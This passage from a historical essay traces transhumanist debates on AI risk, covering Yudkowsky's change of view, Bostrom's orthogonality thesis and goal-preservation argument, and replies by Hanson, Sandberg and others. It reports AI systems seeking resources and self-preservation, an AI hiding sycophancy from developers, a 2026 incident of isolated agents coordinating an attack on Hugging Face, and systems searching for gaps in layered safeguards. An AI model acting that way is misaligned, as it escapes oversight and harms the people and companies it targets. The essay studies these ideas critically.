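More's first complaint was that Joy had ignored twelve years of work by people who thought about these dangers, and had never contacted the Institute before he published. Nobody could have said this about Musick or Voss. Joy also differed from them in wanting people to abandon whole fields, and in writing for a public that More thought was already unreasonably afraid of genetic engineering.

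As a rough comparison, nobody seems to have called den Otter or Powers a Luddite. When den Otter proposed curbing AI research, Fabulich asked him what he meant. When Powers said he shared Joy's concern, Bradbury answered him with arguments and agreed that the debate should continue. Den Otter wanted to delay AI research so that people could upload first, and Powers began by saying he was as "pro-way-out-tech" as anybody on the list. Musick had given a similar assurance that he wasn't generally a doomsayer.

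So membership probably helped because it showed other members that the person giving the warning liked technology. Joy's career should have done the same for him, and Clark's surprise shows that it nearly did. His proposal to stop seems to be the reason he didn't get a friendlier hearing.

In an essay published in 2005, Bostrom wrote that "Transhumanism does not entail technological optimism", and that misuse of future technology could even make intelligent life extinct. He too counted the 150,000 deaths a day, and thought they were a reason to move quickly, other things being equal. But he made avoiding extinction the one non-negotiable requirement, because a humanity that dies out can't become anything better. This answers More's remark about mere survival, since the future More wanted also depended on people surviving.

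## Which of the replies lasted?

The claim that a smarter mind would be kinder was the first to lose its main defender. It was apparently Yudkowsky who told the list in December 1996 that his statement "The Powers will be ethical" rested on a great deal of thinking about machines and goals. By 2004 he was telling members he had been wrong. He explained what happened in between in a series of posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Hanson. Three of them are dated 19, 23 and 24 September 2008 on GreaterWrong (2008), a mirror of the forum LessWrong.

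### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky wrote that his younger self, whom he called "Eliezer1997", had taken a mysterious and mistaken view of morality. He was slow to give it up. In March 2000 he acknowledged that advanced minds might not converge on one goal. In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, about how designers could give a machine good goals. But he recalled in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that he had treated this as something to do "just to be sure". He was still unsure whether a superintelligence could really turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

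Yudkowsky lost his last doubts while trying to write a science-fiction story about a device that had no mind and had not evolved, but still forced events towards a particular outcome. He compared the device with human intelligence and natural selection, and decided that all three were what he called optimisation processes, which squeeze the future into a narrow range of possibilities. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (Yudkowsky and Ruby) dates the end of this change to 2003.

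A reader of the 2008 post thought most of the events in it had happened about a year earlier than it said, and remembered feeling "intense relief" when *Creating Friendly AI* came out. Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure of the order of events, or even the years. Perhaps the reader was thinking of when Yudkowsky began to plan for an unkind machine, while Yudkowsky was thinking of when he stopped doubting that one was possible.

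He now pictured a mind as something like an engine. It takes in information, uses a model to predict what each possible action would lead to, and scores the outcomes with a "utility function". It then takes the action with the best score. A designer can replace the utility function without making the machine less clever, so the same machine could pursue human happiness or paperclips. This put Bostrom's 1998 distinction between knowing what is right and wanting to do it into a form that an engineer could use.

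Yudkowsky then concluded that the goal system he had designed in 1997 would definitely have wiped out humanity without achieving anything. It would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. Clemmensen had come close to describing this in 1996, when he argued that more intelligence would help with almost any goal. A machine that gathers the means to every goal before it has settled on one presumably has no reason to stop.

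A commenter called Roko objected that some minds, including his own, don't work like this engine. He had also seen no evidence that minds which modify themselves tend to become such engines. Yudkowsky agreed about people, whom he called "hacks". A single possible exception is enough to refute the claim that every superintelligence must be kind, but Roko's objection matters because the exception doesn't show how likely an unkind one is.

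### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom already had the doubt in 1998, and he turned it into a published argument. His 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI describes a machine that sets out to make paperclips and ends up turning "first all of earth" and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories (quoted in Ough 2025, *The Anti-Catastrophe League*).

In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Bostrom named the general claim the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which let him avoid the dispute about moral truth. Even if there are moral facts that would necessarily move any fully rational being who grasped them to act, a machine could lack whatever makes those facts motivating and still plan superbly.

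The same paper generalised Clemmensen's point about intermediate goals. Bostrom argued that machines with very different final goals would nearly all try to survive, keep those goals, improve their minds and technology, and acquire resources.

The orthogonality thesis is hard to dispute as a claim about what is possible, and it seems to have ended the reply Yudkowsky gave in 1998. But nobody builds an AI by picking a goal at random from all the possible ones, so a warning also needs some reason to think that the goals people try to build in will go wrong.

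Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, summarises their argument that rapid self-improvement will warp whatever values designers try to give an AI beyond recognition, and that keeping people alive won't be the most efficient way to achieve the goals it ends up with. The reviewer dates this story mostly to between 2005 and 2008. But Clemmensen had posted the part about people dying as a side effect in August 1996, and four days before that Sandberg had said that an AI would probably change its preassigned goals.

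The warping is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's claim that machines will want to keep their goals, unless the warping happens early, before the machine understands itself well enough to prevent it.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Sandberg was one of its first researchers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky later co-wrote *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which discusses safety and the question of when an AI would have moral status. That question matters to anyone who thinks machines might deserve to replace people.

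### Would a smarter machine know what people meant?

A more modest hope survived Yudkowsky's change of mind, which was that a superintelligence should be able to work out what people want even if it doesn't discover what is right. Bostrom had relied on this in December 1998, when he said a superintelligence wouldn't misread the word "human".

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, defended a version of it in June 2006. In 2001 he had proposed building an AI to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and rewarding it for making people happy. Yudkowsky wanted to use this proposal in a paper as an example of failure, because the machine might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied in *Re: Two draft papers*, a mailing list message that he copied to the ExI chat list, the successor to the Extropians list. He thought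 the example was inconsistent because its machine was clever enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human being.

Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is easy, and that the hard part is classifying them as people would. He asked Hibbard to imagine an AI that learns from three human smiles, marked as good examples, and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars, marked as bad ones. It then has to classify new pictures, including smiley faces and galaxies. One rule that fits the original examples accepts only human smiles, while another also accepts smiley faces. The new pictures don't show which rule the designers intended, and more computing power doesn't help, because the missing information is about the designers.

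Hibbard replied that people nearly all agree about what is human, so a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify as they do, "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". Yudkowsky was right about the logic, and Hibbard more or less conceded this with his "if". The machine must have the goal of agreeing with people before its intelligence will help it do so, and designers have to give it that goal.

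Hibbard's predictions about method held up better. By 2004 he was proposing that a machine should learn what happiness is from human agreement, and keep learning as people changed. A related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, now trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. According to Ough, every major language model depends on it, and two of the researchers who helped create it had worked at Bostrom's institute.

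The method also has a mild form of the fault that Yudkowsky described. In January 2026, More complained that AI systems flatter their users by calling their questions brilliant. People tend to like agreement, so a system that learns from their approval may learn to please them when they want it to be right. Developers can see flattery and correct it, which supports Hibbard's preference for continued training, but a machine that learned to hide such a fault would be harder to correct.

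Hibbard also wrote that nobody could prove an AI would stay friendly forever, and that "more likely" was about the best anyone could do. Yudkowsky had little to offer instead. When Hibbard mentioned *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky said he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard piece of mathematics, and that only some of its criticisms of other people's methods still held.

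### Hanson's reply after 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the question of a runaway AI again on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Hanson now granted that growth could become far faster, as it had after farming and again after the industrial revolution, but he doubted that this would happen in one place. Earlier speed-ups had spread through whole economies, he argued, because progress consists of many small innovations that people copy and sell. Yudkowsky thought that a small change in design could matter enormously, as it seems to have done between ape and human brains, and that a machine rewriting itself wouldn't need to trade for improvements.

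Yudkowsky and Hanson didn't settle their debate. The book that collects it also contains material by Sotala, a second debate held at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, and a paper by Yudkowsky of about 150 pages.

Hanson's point about copying improves on what he wrote in 1996. With two laboratories again six months apart and machines that double in ability every week, a leader that keeps every improvement to itself is 26 doublings ahead. If half of its progress reaches the rival at once, it is 13 doublings ahead, still a factor of about eight thousand. To stay within a factor of two, the rival would have to receive about 96 per cent of the leader's progress. So copying protects people against a moderately fast leader but hardly at all against the kind Yudkowsky feared.

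Copying also gives the rivals no reason to care what happens to people. Two recent proposals try to use the law to give them one. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that people and AIs are now in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other does, though both would lose heavily in the conflict. They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue, which corporations already have. People and AIs could then make many small deals, and either side would lose future deals if it attacked.

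This is Hanson's picture of August 1996 with the reasoning filled in, and Burkhead, who thought corporations were already a kind of machine, would probably have recognised it. It works only while the AI gains more from trade than from attacking. Suppose an AI expects 50 units of benefit from future trade with people. It could seize 200 units, but fighting would cost it 180. Attacking gains it only 20, so it keeps trading. If it grows stronger and the fight would cost only 100, attacking gains it 100, and trade no longer prevents an attack. The expected benefit of trade may also shrink as people become less useful. Salib discussed worries about comparative advantage, where Forste's similar argument ran into trouble, in the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025).

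Guive Assadi's version doesn't depend on people staying useful. He told AXRP in February 2026 that AIs with property would come to rely on the property system, and wouldn't kill or rob people because that would undermine it. Part of his case is that today's best AI will be obsolete when a better one arrives, so it may fear being robbed in turn if the strong are allowed to rob the obsolete. Rules that protect obsolete AIs would then protect people too.

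I have seen no better argument for expecting indifferent machines to leave people's property alone, but it has two gaps. An AI that can upgrade itself may not expect to become obsolete. AIs could also respect one another's property but not people's, as the European powers did in Africa. The interview covers both problems, so Assadi was clearly aware of them.

Mark Miller, a computer scientist, puts more trust in competition. He debated Yudkowsky for four hours in Foresight Institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty that bans superintelligence. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Miller thinks such a pause would make a single AI more likely to end up in control, which he regards as the greatest danger. Max More had made a similar point against Bill Joy in 2000.

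The two men also discussed whether secure computers could keep AIs out of what isn't theirs. This would usefully supplement mutual policing, since the protection would work even when nobody was watching. They discussed seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved mathematically that its code does what they specified. They also discussed Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in a memory chip by rapidly reading the neighbouring rows. The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works properly, and Rowhammer makes it misbehave.

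There has been at least one real case of many AIs acting together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which the company meant to keep isolated, found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. The rest didn't prevent it. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a post with the same title that the attack mainly involved one internal OpenAI model, and that a second OpenAI model accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. These agents were hardly independent rivals, so the case is weak evidence about Hanson's reply and more relevant to Bostrom's worry that later machines would share the first one's values.

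### Who still welcomes successors?

Hanson's later writing is more about succession than deterrence. In his 2023 Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he borrows Moravec's phrase and compares AIs to people who will one day live in space. He argues that before any space people exist, nobody has an evolutionary reason to be hostile to them in general, because they will be our descendants as much as the people who stay on Earth. He thinks the same is true of AIs, which will spread into the space of possible minds.

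Hanson allowed one exception: some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. Applied to AI, this exception seems to cover nearly everyone, since most parents today can expect their grandchildren to be human and presumably worse than AIs at whatever AIs are good at. Hanson could answer that AIs descend from all of us through culture, but parents have no evolutionary reason to care about that kind of descent. The comparison with space settlement also leaves out the people alive now, whom settlers would have no need to displace.

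Hanson gave a more recent interview, *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, for The Trajectory's series in which Daniel Faggella asks guests what kinds of intelligence would deserve to take over from humanity. That is a better question than de Vries asked in 1996, because it allows for successors that wouldn't deserve to. Hanson warned that our civilisation is losing its ability to adapt and will probably collapse, giving way to a more adaptive one. He may be right, but adaptability makes a successor likely to last without making it worthy. Musick's "Survival of the fittest" had the same weakness. An interviewer for the Info-Tech Research Group introduced Hanson as someone who thinks AI will almost certainly replace humans as a species, though those are the interviewer's words.

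The Mindplex report on the January 2026 debate is more enthusiastic. It is apparently by Giulio Prisco, who had called the event "An Extropian festival" on a transhumanist list. He places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp", believes that the future belongs to superintelligence, and wants people to think of AIs as their mind children and as part of humanity. He hopes this will make peaceful coexistence possible, so he isn't asking people to step aside. But his hope depends on the machines regarding people as family too, and he gives no reason to expect that.

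The idea has also reached people who build AI. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) begins with a Silicon Valley dinner party whose host told his guests, all of whom worked in AI, that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, and that they could upload their minds instead. This is a second-hand paraphrase of one host. Like More, he was hoping to live on himself, which is a different wish from de Vries's.

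### The list's old members meet again

On 9 January 2026 More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the futurist Natasha Vita-More debated AI online, with an introduction by Voss. In *AI and Human Change* (2025), Vita-More had invited people to hear "Four longtime friends with different views". The fullest account is Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026). It is an unsigned summary, so its details should be treated with some caution, but it agrees with Mindplex's account on the main positions.

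More's position has changed least since 2000. He said that any assessment of the risks must include the harm of not building advanced AI, since everyone is dying of ageing and AI might help. He also said that only a global authoritarian regime could stop its development. Both points were in his answer to Joy. In *The rise of AI beware binary thinking*, Wood (2023), a futurist who otherwise admires More, objected that an earlier essay of More's along these lines seemed to offer only a choice between stopping AI out of fear and hurrying towards its benefits. The objection still applies, because governments could restrict the most dangerous systems and leave medical research alone.

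More also asked why many AIs, with different training and under different pressures, would all turn against people, and why some of them wouldn't settle for a result that was good enough. He has long doubted that AI would quickly become superhuman. Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis*, written in reply to the list's 1998 discussion of Vinge, quotes him questioning an immediate jump from human-level to superhuman AI. In June 2025, More published the essay "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in *Extropic Thoughts*.

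Indifferent machines could endanger people without agreeing on anything, so the question is a good one only for those who expect machines to be hostile. Each machine would just have to want more resources and have no wish to spare people. Machines satisfied with limited resources would be safer, but they would have to restrain any that wanted more, or those machines would gradually take whatever the others had left.

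Yudkowsky's answer to More also answers Forste, who had hoped in 1996 that a mind with many projects would be harmless. Yudkowsky argued that a machine with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, will treat you much as a machine with one goal would. Bill Gates wants many things, he said, but he isn't going to give you a billion dollars. But a billion dollars is too large a sum for the comparison. The earth's share of the sun's light is so small that leaving it to people would be like giving away less than $100 of a $100 billion fortune. A very rich man could spare that without noticing. Some rich men do give money to strangers, while others won't give even a small sum because the strangers don't matter to them. A machine with a thousand goals is more likely to have one that includes people, and Yudkowsky simply assumed that none would.

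More found Yudkowsky's case compelling as storytelling but not as proof, and others have said much the same. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the people who fear AI have a central figure in Yudkowsky but no standard argument to respond to. Clark (2025), in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, recalled being on the same mailing list as Goertzel and Yudkowsky in the late 1990s and disagreeing with Goertzel on some things. This time he sided with Goertzel, who admits that nobody can be certain AI won't cause extinction but thinks it a "tremendous failure of imagination" to conclude that everyone will die. That is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's confidence, but it mostly doesn't apply to the warnings of 1996, because neither Voss nor More claimed that disaster was certain. Finney's point about Joy, that the odds matter and not just the stakes, didn't require anyone to think the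 odds were tiny either.

Sandberg has kept his temperament but changed some of his reasons. In August 1996 he treated an AI's changeable goals as a problem for Voss's plan. He now thinks messy systems with unclear, changeable objectives are closer to how human brains work, and may be safe enough if people surround them with several layers of imperfect protection. He calls this the Swiss cheese model, since the holes in one slice rarely line up with those in the next.

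If the layers fail independently, five layers that each stop nine attempts in ten let through one attempt in a hundred thousand. But a system that makes a million attempts would still get through about ten times, and a clever one would look for places where the holes line up. Sandberg conceded that the layers will eventually fail, and said the practical question was whether people could build enough of them. That seems a sensible way to treat AIs of roughly human ability. It works less well as they improve, and Yudkowsky was talking about machines far beyond human ability.

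Vita-More combined two of the list's replies, trade and merging with the machines. She wanted "bilateral alignment", in which people give some weight to an AI's preferences instead of keeping it restrained. She pointed out that people stop trading with someone who keeps all the gains. This is good advice for dealing with a partner who can walk away, but it has the same limit as Hanson's reply, because a superintelligence might not need the trade.

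### Yudkowsky's new case for waiting

Yudkowsky has moved the furthest. In 1999 he feared that one person with nanotechnology could destroy the world, and concluded that people should build AI as fast as they could. He still fears such misuse, and jokes that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. But he now wants states to control both AI and biotechnology. He said that if the United States and China agreed to ban superintelligence and North Korea broke the ban, the two countries should bomb its data centres with conventional weapons. Den Otter, who wanted AI research "curbed", had thought that outlawing things never stopped anything. Sandberg told the panel that treaties have more force than people expect, but that AI is getting smaller and more efficient, and so harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

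He objects to any "black box" method, in which designers train a system without understanding how it works inside. He once hoped to design a friendly AI from scratch with a clean structure. After watching how the industry behaves, he doubts that even this would go well.

His bigger reversal was on enhancement. In September 1998 he told den Otter that improving people was too slow, and he trusted enhanced people less than AIs. Now he has "some hope" for enhancement, because many people start out friendly and others can check whether making them cleverer has changed that. He argued that an AI saying the right things today gives no such assurance about its behaviour once it is much smarter than its makers. Mindplex reports that he remains sceptical about merging with AI, which is a different proposal from making people cleverer without it.

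Yudkowsky suggested that a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads could modify one of their number, watch what happened, and work carefully towards greater intelligence. Sandberg also favours uploading, which he calls whole brain emulation, because the result would at least begin with human values. Den Otter had proposed a group like this in 1999, and Yudkowsky had objected that the first upload to get ahead would become the only Power. The same could happen to Yudkowsky's hundred unless the changes are small enough for the other ninety-nine to undo. Small changes take years, and nobody else could be allowed to build a superintelligence in the meantime. Den Otter had asked for those years, and Yudkowsky had told him that humanity couldn't wait that long.
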